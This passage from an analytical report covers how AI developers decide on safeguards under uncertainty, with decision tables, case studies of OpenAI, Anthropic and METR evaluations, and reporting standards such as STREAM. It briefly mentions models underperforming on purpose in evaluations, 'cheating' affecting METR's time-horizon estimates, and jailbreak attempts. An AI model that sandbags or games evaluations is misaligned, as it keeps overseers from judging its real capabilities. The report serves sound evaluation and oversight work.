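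Minimax regret has a stranger problem, which is that the choice depends on the menu. Suppose the developer could also cancel the model, at a cost of 90 if it is below the threshold and 5 if it is above. The best possible cost above the threshold falls from 35 to 5, so the regrets change:

| Action | Regret if below | Regret if above | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safeguards | 0 | 95 | 95 |
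| Strong safeguards | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| Delay | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Cancel | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Adding cancellation makes the rule select delay instead of strong safeguards, even though neither of those actions has changed and the rule doesn't select cancellation. Under expected cost or the worst-case rule, adding a third action never reverses the ranking of the other two.

Some people accept this behaviour because, if cancelling is a real option, strong safeguards do give up more of what the developer could have saved, which is what regret is supposed to measure. The rule is also harder to manipulate than it looks, because adding a dominated option, such as the safeguards costing 15 and 65, leaves the best cost in each state unchanged and so cannot change the choice. But an opponent of release can still change the recommendation by adding cancellation to the list, even if nobody's view of the model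 changes. A developer that uses minimax regret should fix the list of options before seeing the test results and report whether removing any one of them changes the choice.

In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor listed conditions that seem reasonable for a rule that makes choices without probabilities, and proved that no rule can satisfy them all. Minimizing expected loss does well on consistency, but it requires a probability that is often missing.

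### The costs are contested too

Break-even points look precise, but they depend on costs that may be less certain than the probabilities. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change to the illustrative table | Strong safeguards become better than standard at | Delay becomes better than strong safeguards at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% |
| Harm above the threshold is ten times as large | 2% | 5% |
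| Strong safeguards cost 80 above the threshold | 33% | 36% |
| Strong safeguards cost 30 above the threshold | 12.5% | never |

If strong safeguards cost more than about 81 when the capability is above the threshold, they never have the lowest expected cost, and the developer should switch directly from standard safeguards to delay at a probability of 35%.

Multiplying the harm by ten divides both break-even points by ten. When AI helps with laboratory work and planning, Righetti's 90% interval for yearly deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250. Because the harm is so uncertain, a developer and its critics may agree about the probability and still disagree about what to do.

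The effect of safeguards is also hard to put into a table. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could try ten times and each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would still succeed 59% of the time. OpenAI also monitors accounts and blocks some requests with separate software, so the real success rate could be much lower. The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the entry should be 60 or 30.

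The downsides of caution are easier to observe. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable training runs adds about 20% to the computing they need. OpenAI also warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work. A developer bears many of these downsides itself, while the public would bear most of the harm from an attack. If the developer counts only its own losses, it will set the break-even points too high.

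Agreeing on the entries before testing limits bias, because nobody knows yet which values would favour the action they want. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places the criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before any analysis of the risk. Agreeing early still leaves the developer to decide how many deaths would be as bad as a month's delay.

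### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision making for problems of this kind. Analysts list possible actions and uncertain assumptions, then calculate how each action performs under many combinations of those assumptions. They look for an action that performs acceptably across many cases, rather than the best action under one agreed forecast. They then identify the cases in which it fails badly and try to improve the action.

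A small version uses nine cases, with three probabilities that the model is above the threshold and three sizes of harm. Each cell shows how far the expected cost of standard safeguards, strong safeguards and delay, in that order, is above the cheapest action for that case:

| Harm above the threshold | p = 10% | p = 35% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0 / 7.5 / 30 | 0 / 1.25 / 17.5 | 5 / 0 / 10 |
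| As in the original table | 0 / 5 / 25 | 7.5 / 0 / 7.5 | 25 / 5 / 0 |
| Twice as large | 0 / 0 / 15 | 35 / 10 / 0 | 85 / 35 / 0 |

Strong safeguards come within 10 units of the lowest loss in eight of the nine cases, standard safeguards in six and delay in five. Strong safeguards do much worse than the best action only when the model is probably dangerous and the harm is double the original estimate. The developer could release the model with strong safeguards to a small group of users and promise to withdraw it if specified evidence of danger appears. This would reduce the loss in the bad case without incurring the loss from delay in the others.

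Critics can object that the scores depend on the analyst's choice of the nine cases and the tolerance of 10 units. They are right, since adding more cases with large harms would improve the score for delay, just as adding cells to a scenario grid changes how many exceed a threshold. The objection has less force against the description of the bad case, because a developer can investigate whether the harm could be that large without deciding how many cases belong in the table. Robust decision making works best for finding and repairing weak plans. If an action fails in one case that nobody can exclude or repair, the developer still has to decide how much that case matters.

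### The "cannot rule out" rule

AI developers have often acted without giving a probability, by adding safeguards unless the evidence shows that a model is below the threshold.

Anthropic stated this rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its policy at the time required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the protections concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the model did clearly better than its predecessor on important tests, so the company applied them. It said it might later remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. A reversible precaution does less harm if it proves unnecessary, so a lower probability of danger is enough to justify it.

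OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run code. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns whether a system can meaningfully help novices create a known biological or chemical threat. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI treated the system as High even though it had no definitive evidence that the system met this threshold.

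The test results were mixed. The system answered four of ten very hard biology questions correctly, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But the testers had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which tends to exaggerate the improvement. On a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, the system scored below the median expert. Seven outside experts thought that the system could help graduate students a great deal, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills. They also found mistakes that could set a partly experienced user back by months.

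OpenAI's best argument was that although each recent model had improved only slightly, many slight improvements could together cross the threshold. Suppose each release raised novices' success rate by two percentage points and a trial could detect only gains of at least ten. Five releases would add ten points, yet a trial comparing each model with the one before would probably find nothing. A rule that waited for clear evidence of a change between releases could therefore miss the crossing.

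Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in Fortune (2025), said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without comprehensive safeguards. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic threats, also praised the decision to act without definitive evidence. Both sources support taking precautions before the evidence is definitive, but neither gives a probability at which precaution should begin.

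### Tests that can clear a model but not convict it

OpenAI used the rule again in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. High capability in cyber security means that a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, which it could do by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests the company used as early warnings: professional hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and attacks on simulated networks.

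The company considered passing all three evaluations necessary but not sufficient for High capability, so a model that failed any of them was below the threshold, but one that passed them all could still be on either side. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. It completed 12 of the 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, though an attack counted as completed if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts. The simulated networks also lacked the active defences of a hardened target.

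How much a pass should raise the probability depends on how often models below the threshold also pass. Take an illustrative prior probability of 10% and assume that every High model passes. If a quarter of other models would pass too, Bayes' rule gives

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25) ≈ 31%

If half of them would pass, the probability is only about 18%. With the costs in the original table, strong safeguards are worthwhile in the first case but not quite in the second. Earlier models all failed at least one test, which suggests that passing isn't routine. But they were weaker, so their failures are weak evidence about a model that falls just short of the threshold.

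An outside company, Irregular, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of its most realistic multi-stage attack scenarios. This was evidence against the model's ability to automate whole operations, but it didn't rule out High capability in cybersecurity, because a model could also qualify by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The same system card shows that the rule doesn't always lead to a High classification. OpenAI ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement after GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as its predecessor on one research-engineering test and slightly worse on another.

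### What the rule leaves unsaid

When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, it is also making a judgment about how to weigh the harm safeguards could prevent against the burden they impose. If a 5% chance that a model is above the threshold is enough to justify strong safeguards, the harm they prevent when it is above must be at least 19 times the burden they impose when it is below, since 1/(1 + 19) = 5%. That ratio is plausible for a pandemic and less obviously so for ordinary computer crime. Unless the developer states a probability, an outsider cannot tell whether it means 5% or 40%.

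The public can also mistake a precaution for a finding. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could fully automate cyber attacks, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the model "hits" High. Altman's wording is simpler, but it misdescribes the evidence.

Evaluators can also apply caution more than once. When OpenAI checks whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows evaluators to use a conservative upper bound if a model may be underperforming on purpose. If they then treat an unresolved result as a crossing, they have been cautious at three stages. Each step may be sensible, but together they prevent readers from working out how capable the developer thinks the model is. A decision table avoids this by using the best estimate of the probability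 and accounting for the severity of a mistake separately.

The rule is also only as protective as the safeguards it triggers. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework guarantees no particular safeguards. A post about the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, adds that outsiders have essentially no way to check whether OpenAI has the required security controls. Both criticisms would apply equally to a developer that used careful probabilities.

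A stronger defence of the "cannot rule out" rule is that it changes who has to produce evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting can leave society exposed. If a developer could release a model with standard safeguards after an unresolved test, it would benefit from weak tests. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, weak tests cost it money, because it can use cheaper safeguards only after a convincing result. This is a good reason to use the rule while tests are poor, provided that the developer also publishes its best estimate.

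### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

In August 2026 OpenAI applied the rule to a more serious threshold. A model is at the Critical level for cyber security if it can do either of two things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal

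OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that early results and expert assessments meant it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and gained control of the computer running the browser. The browser attack is much more direct evidence that Astra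 meets the threshold's definition than a high benchmark score is.

Two days later OpenAI released Astra, with tighter limits on its advanced cyber capabilities. The framework doesn't forbid release at the Critical level, but it requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI judged that its new safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Someone who had read the illustrative table literally might have expected further delay, since delay has the lowest expected loss above 50%.

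In the table, this is like lowering the loss for strong safeguards above the threshold from 60 to 30. Strong safeguards then have a lower loss than delay in both states, so no probability of danger would justify waiting. Once OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, the important disagreement was about how well the safeguards worked, which more evidence of the model's capability could not settle.

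The decision also came while OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August. If a developer can change the consequences of crossing a threshold as a model approaches it, the threshold is a weaker commitment than it appears.

### METR's judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours. Despite this range, METR said it did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

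Other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that Sol was not much better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. If those models could not automate AI research, Sol probably couldn't either.

The demanding threshold also helps the argument, because an evaluator doesn't need a precise measurement to judge that a model is far below it. To be Critical, a model must either be a superhuman research scientist or enable progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. The same uncertainty would matter much more for OpenAI's High threshold, which is equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

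The evidence has weaknesses. A trend can show what to expect from a typical new model, but not whether this one is an unusual leap, which is what a safety evaluation should detect. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, the company under evaluation. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, although METR says the company's review changed none of METR's conclusions. METR warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

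This is a different standard from "cannot rule out". METR reported what it believed after considering all the evidence, and did not treat an unresolved measurement as a crossed threshold. Its approach makes better use of indirect evidence, while OpenAI's gives more protection if that evidence is misleading. METR's judgement is reasonable as a best estimate, but to decide on safeguards, a developer would also have to consider how bad an error would be.

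### When another test is worth its cost

When a result is unresolved, another test helps with the decision of a developer minimising expected cost only if some possible result would change the action and the expected saving exceeds the cost of the test.

Return to the original table and suppose the probability that the model is above the threshold is 35%. Strong safeguards are best, with an expected cost of 27.5. Consider two possible tests:

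| | Weaker test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the model is above | 60% | 80% |
| Chance of a warning if the model is below | 40% | 20% |
| Probability of "above" after a warning | 45% | 68% |
| Best action after a warning | Strong safeguards | Delay |
| Probability of "above" after no warning | 26% | 12% |
| Best action after no warning | Strong safeguards | Standard safeguards |
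| Expected saving | 0 | about 6 |

The weaker test changes the probability, but either result leaves it between 20% and 50%. The developer would use strong safeguards in both cases, so the test is not worth running. The stronger test could lead the developer to delay or to use standard safeguards. It reduces the expected cost from 27.5 to about 21.4, so it is worth running if it costs less than about six units, including the cost of waiting for the result.

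If the developer could learn the state for certain, its cost would be 0 below the threshold and 35 above it, for an expected cost of 0.35 × 35 = 12.25. The expected cost without that information is 27.5, so information about the threshold is worth at most 27.5 − 12.25 = 15.25 units. A longer programme of tests that costs 20 units would be a mistake here, however accurate it was.

Whether a test is worth running depends on the decision rule. The worst-case rule and minimax regret don't use probabilities, so when either is applied again after the result, the test can change the decision only if it removes a state from the table. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, a warning leaves the safeguard level unchanged, so a test can change the level only by ruling out the dangerous capability. By that standard, OpenAI's tests of Astra after 7 August would have been worthwhile only if they might have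 ruled out Critical capability. But the tests could also show which attacks the safeguards had to stop, and developers can use the results when they assess later models.

METR reached its judgement about Sol and the Critical threshold without choosing between time-horizon estimates of 11 and 270 hours. A better estimate would therefore change that judgement only if it were high enough to outweigh the benchmarks and the trend. It would be more useful to someone deciding about a lower threshold, where the two figures could lead to different safeguards.

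## What reporting standards ask for and what developers publish

Outsiders can check a developer's judgement about safeguards only if the developer publishes the results and reasoning behind it. Developers publish most of this in a model report (or system card), the document released with a new AI model. Several standards and guides now set out what evaluators should report, but they are clearer about the uncertainty around a single result than about results under other assumptions.

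### STREAM

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. The criteria fall into six categories: relevance to a threat, test construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and interpretation. They apply to the reporting rather than the test, so a badly designed evaluation can still meet all of them.

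One criterion requires "confidence intervals (or other uncertainty measures)" and the number of runs. Another covers "ablation experiments or multiple alternative testing conditions", such as different tools or weaker safeguards. (An ablation changes or removes part of a set-up to see how much it matters.) A developer that ran no such tests can still fully meet the second criterion by saying so and explaining why.

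That criterion also doesn't cover alternative scoring methods or statistical models. If a developer departs from the scoring method that a benchmark's designers recommend, STREAM requires it to disclose and justify the change, but not to publish the score under both methods.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criteria with results for an invented model:

| Set-up | Mean score | 95% interval | Best run |
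|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% | 42.1 to 52.5% | 68.8% |
| More scaffolding | 52.6% | 47.9 to 57.3% | 71.2% |
| More scaffolding, higher resource limits, best of five answers | 63.7% | 58.9 to 68.5% | 81.9% |

In another of their examples, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. By that threshold, the result from the standard set-up in this table rules the capability out, and its whole interval is below 60%. The result from the third set-up doesn't rule it out. A developer that published only the first row would report its sampling uncertainty properly but omit the result that changes the conclusion.

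The third row changes three things at once, so readers can't tell which one raised the score. A scenario grid would need eight cells to separate them. The row may also have a different target quantity, because the evaluator keeps the highest-scoring of five answers. An attacker could do the same only by recognising which answer was best.

STREAM lets evaluators choose their uncertainty measure. McCaslin and colleagues describe the 47.3% as an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, which implies a 95% interval of about ±5.1 points (1.96 × 8.2/√10). This nearly matches the interval in the table, which therefore seems to cover variation between runs but not the choice of questions. In NIST AI 800-3's terms, it is an interval for benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy. Another developer could meet the same criterion with a much wider interval that also covers the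 choice of questions.

The criteria on interpretation require a developer to explain how the evidence led to its conclusion, what evidence would have changed that conclusion, and whether notable disagreements arose. In one example, a developer tells two government institutes beforehand that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that AI raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. Counting conditions makes the rule easy to check but gives all five equal weight. A model that raised novices' success by 60 points and met only one other condition would stay at the lower level.

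### NIST AI 800-2 and the EU code

NIST released a public draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still linked to the draft. The NIST centre that wrote the draft has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

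Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. The draft identifies two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test questions, so it is more specific than STREAM about what an interval might cover.

The draft is looser about other assumptions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's caution that an analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format". The draft also discusses sensitivity analyses, which repeat a test under changed settings. The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and ask evaluators to reword prompts, alter the test environment and report how performance changes. They tested 14 models and found that agents often coped well with technical faults but failed when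 someone rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning.

They also recommend running every task several times and publishing the variation for each one. This matters for misuse because an average score doesn't show whether retrying would help an attacker. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of its runs. If it always fails on the same 30% of tasks, retrying doesn't help. If it fails at random, an attacker with three attempts succeeds about 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³).

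The International Network, which includes nine countries and the EU, wrote its guide for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. Under the guide, evaluators who adjust their prompts or scoring during a test should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Publishing that record would give readers part of a scenario grid with almost no extra work, since the evaluator has already done the runs. But the record covers only the changes the evaluator happened to try, often to get a higher score.

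Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. External validity means that results under test conditions carry over to the real world. Intervals and results under alternative assumptions can help to demonstrate these qualities. For example, a score that falls sharply when someone rewords the prompt is a poor guide to real use. But the three requirements don't specify which interval to report or which assumptions to vary.

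### Three model reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded three model reports against STREAM in October 2025. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out in the spring or early summer, before STREAM existed. For most evaluations, two of the researchers graded the reporting independently, then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to comment. The researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that others might grade some items differently.

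Of the 23 criteria in the researchers' summary, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including 8 that were fully met. Single evaluations met fewer. The best-reported evaluations in the o3 and Claude Opus 4 reports met 11 criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5. The researchers chose these reports for their detail, so the rest of the industry was probably less open at the time.

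Reporting of intervals was inconsistent. All three companies used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on problems in virology laboratory work, but only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for it. Google, in turn, left out the human scores that the other two included. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's six results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level on the others. (The expert score on the virology test came from a harder format, so that comparison understates the experts.)

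None of the reports included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower risk level.

The virology test also shows why alternative scoring matters. OpenAI asked models to pick one correct answer from several, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which helped to create the test, later required models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier format had probably reached a ceiling, which a confidence interval around 59% would not have revealed. SecureBio's recommended method came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, and the question sets differed slightly. Still, a second scoring method would have shown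 readers that the apparent lack of progress depended on the format.

### Reporting since STREAM

Later documents contain some of what was missing. OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex stated what passing or failing its cyber tests would show, as STREAM asks. In September, OpenAI gave specific evidence for its judgement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level.

METR went beyond what STREAM asks for in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by publishing the model's time horizon under three ways of treating cheating. OpenAI has also published Sol's scores under two elicitation set-ups, but for puzzle games rather than a dangerous-capability test.

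These examples show that such reporting is practical, but not that it is common. Reed and colleagues thought model reports were becoming more detailed and recommended repeating their comparison on newer ones. A repeat should record alternative elicitation and alternative scoring separately, since a developer can report either one without the other.

### A short reporting form

The form below combines STREAM's requirements with the grids, averages and decision tables described earlier. The entries use the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, with the same illustrative costs and eight-hour threshold.

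| Item | Example entry | Does STREAM require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | 50% time horizon on the mix of work in METR's full suite | Yes |
| Reference result with interval | 11 h 59 min (5 to 66 hours, covering the draw of tasks) | Yes, except for what the interval covers |
| Grid of alternatives | 16 cells, from 5 h 09 min to 11 h 59 min | Partly: other test conditions, or a reason for having none |
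| Choices that change the conclusion | Removing public tasks or correcting task lengths puts the horizon below eight hours; changing only the curve does not | Partly: evidence that would have changed the conclusion |
| Source of any weights | Equal weights on two analyses, because no evidence clearly favours either | Partly: how much each evaluation contributed |
| Unweighted results beside any average | Chance of exceeding eight hours: 73% and 27%, with an average of 50% | No |
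| Action each result would support | Delay at 73%, strong safeguards at 27%, a tie at 50% | Partly: the action that followed from the actual conclusion |

If the evaluator rules out contamination, the private-task results need their own form.

A developer that can add only one item to its current reports should list the choices that change the conclusion. This takes a sentence or two, and critics can then see which assumption to investigate. If no defensible choice changes the action, the developer can say so and leave out the weights and the average.

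Some developers may resist the last item because they prefer to judge all the evidence together and don't want to commit in advance to a decision based on a test score. Reed and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons for this, and suggest that the developer publish an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk and revise the set as it learns more. The same compromise works for the form, where a developer can state the action it expects to take under each result and then explain any departure. This makes the "cannot rule out" rule easier to examine, because readers can see which results the developer considered serious enough to act on.

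### Length, sensitive details and selective quotation

Most of the form takes little writing. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of STREAM's criteria, and they provide a three-page template. New test runs are a much greater burden than extra pages, especially when a safety team has only days before a release. Under STREAM, a developer can already state that an evaluation is not central to its safety assessment. It would be sensible to complete the full form only for the evaluations that determine which safeguards apply.

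Sensitive details are a harder problem for biology and cyber security. If one tool or method of bypassing safeguards greatly increases a model's ability, a published grid could show attackers where to direct their effort. McCaslin and colleagues recommend withholding such details from the public, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and printing that body's statement in the model report. A developer could also publish the range of results in a grid and withhold the row labels.

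This arrangement protects the details but limits outside scrutiny. A statement that "elicitation followed good practice" is much less useful than one that gives the highest score the independent body saw and confirms that this score would not change the safeguards. Readers also have to trust that the body had enough time and access to disagree.

The last drawback is that people have more results to quote selectively. A company could cite Sol's horizon of 11.3 hours and a critic could cite the figure of over 270 hours, each without mentioning how METR had treated cheating. Publishing one figure doesn't prevent this, because the developer can choose the most convenient result before anyone else sees the others. McCaslin and colleagues argue that routinely publishing alternative results helps combat such cherry-picking.

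The developer can reduce the remaining risk by putting the range of alternatives in the same sentence as the reference result. For Claude Opus 4.6, the sentence could read, "The estimated horizon is 12 hours, but other defensible analyses give estimates as low as 5." Someone could still quote only the first half, but any reader who checked the source would immediately see the rest.
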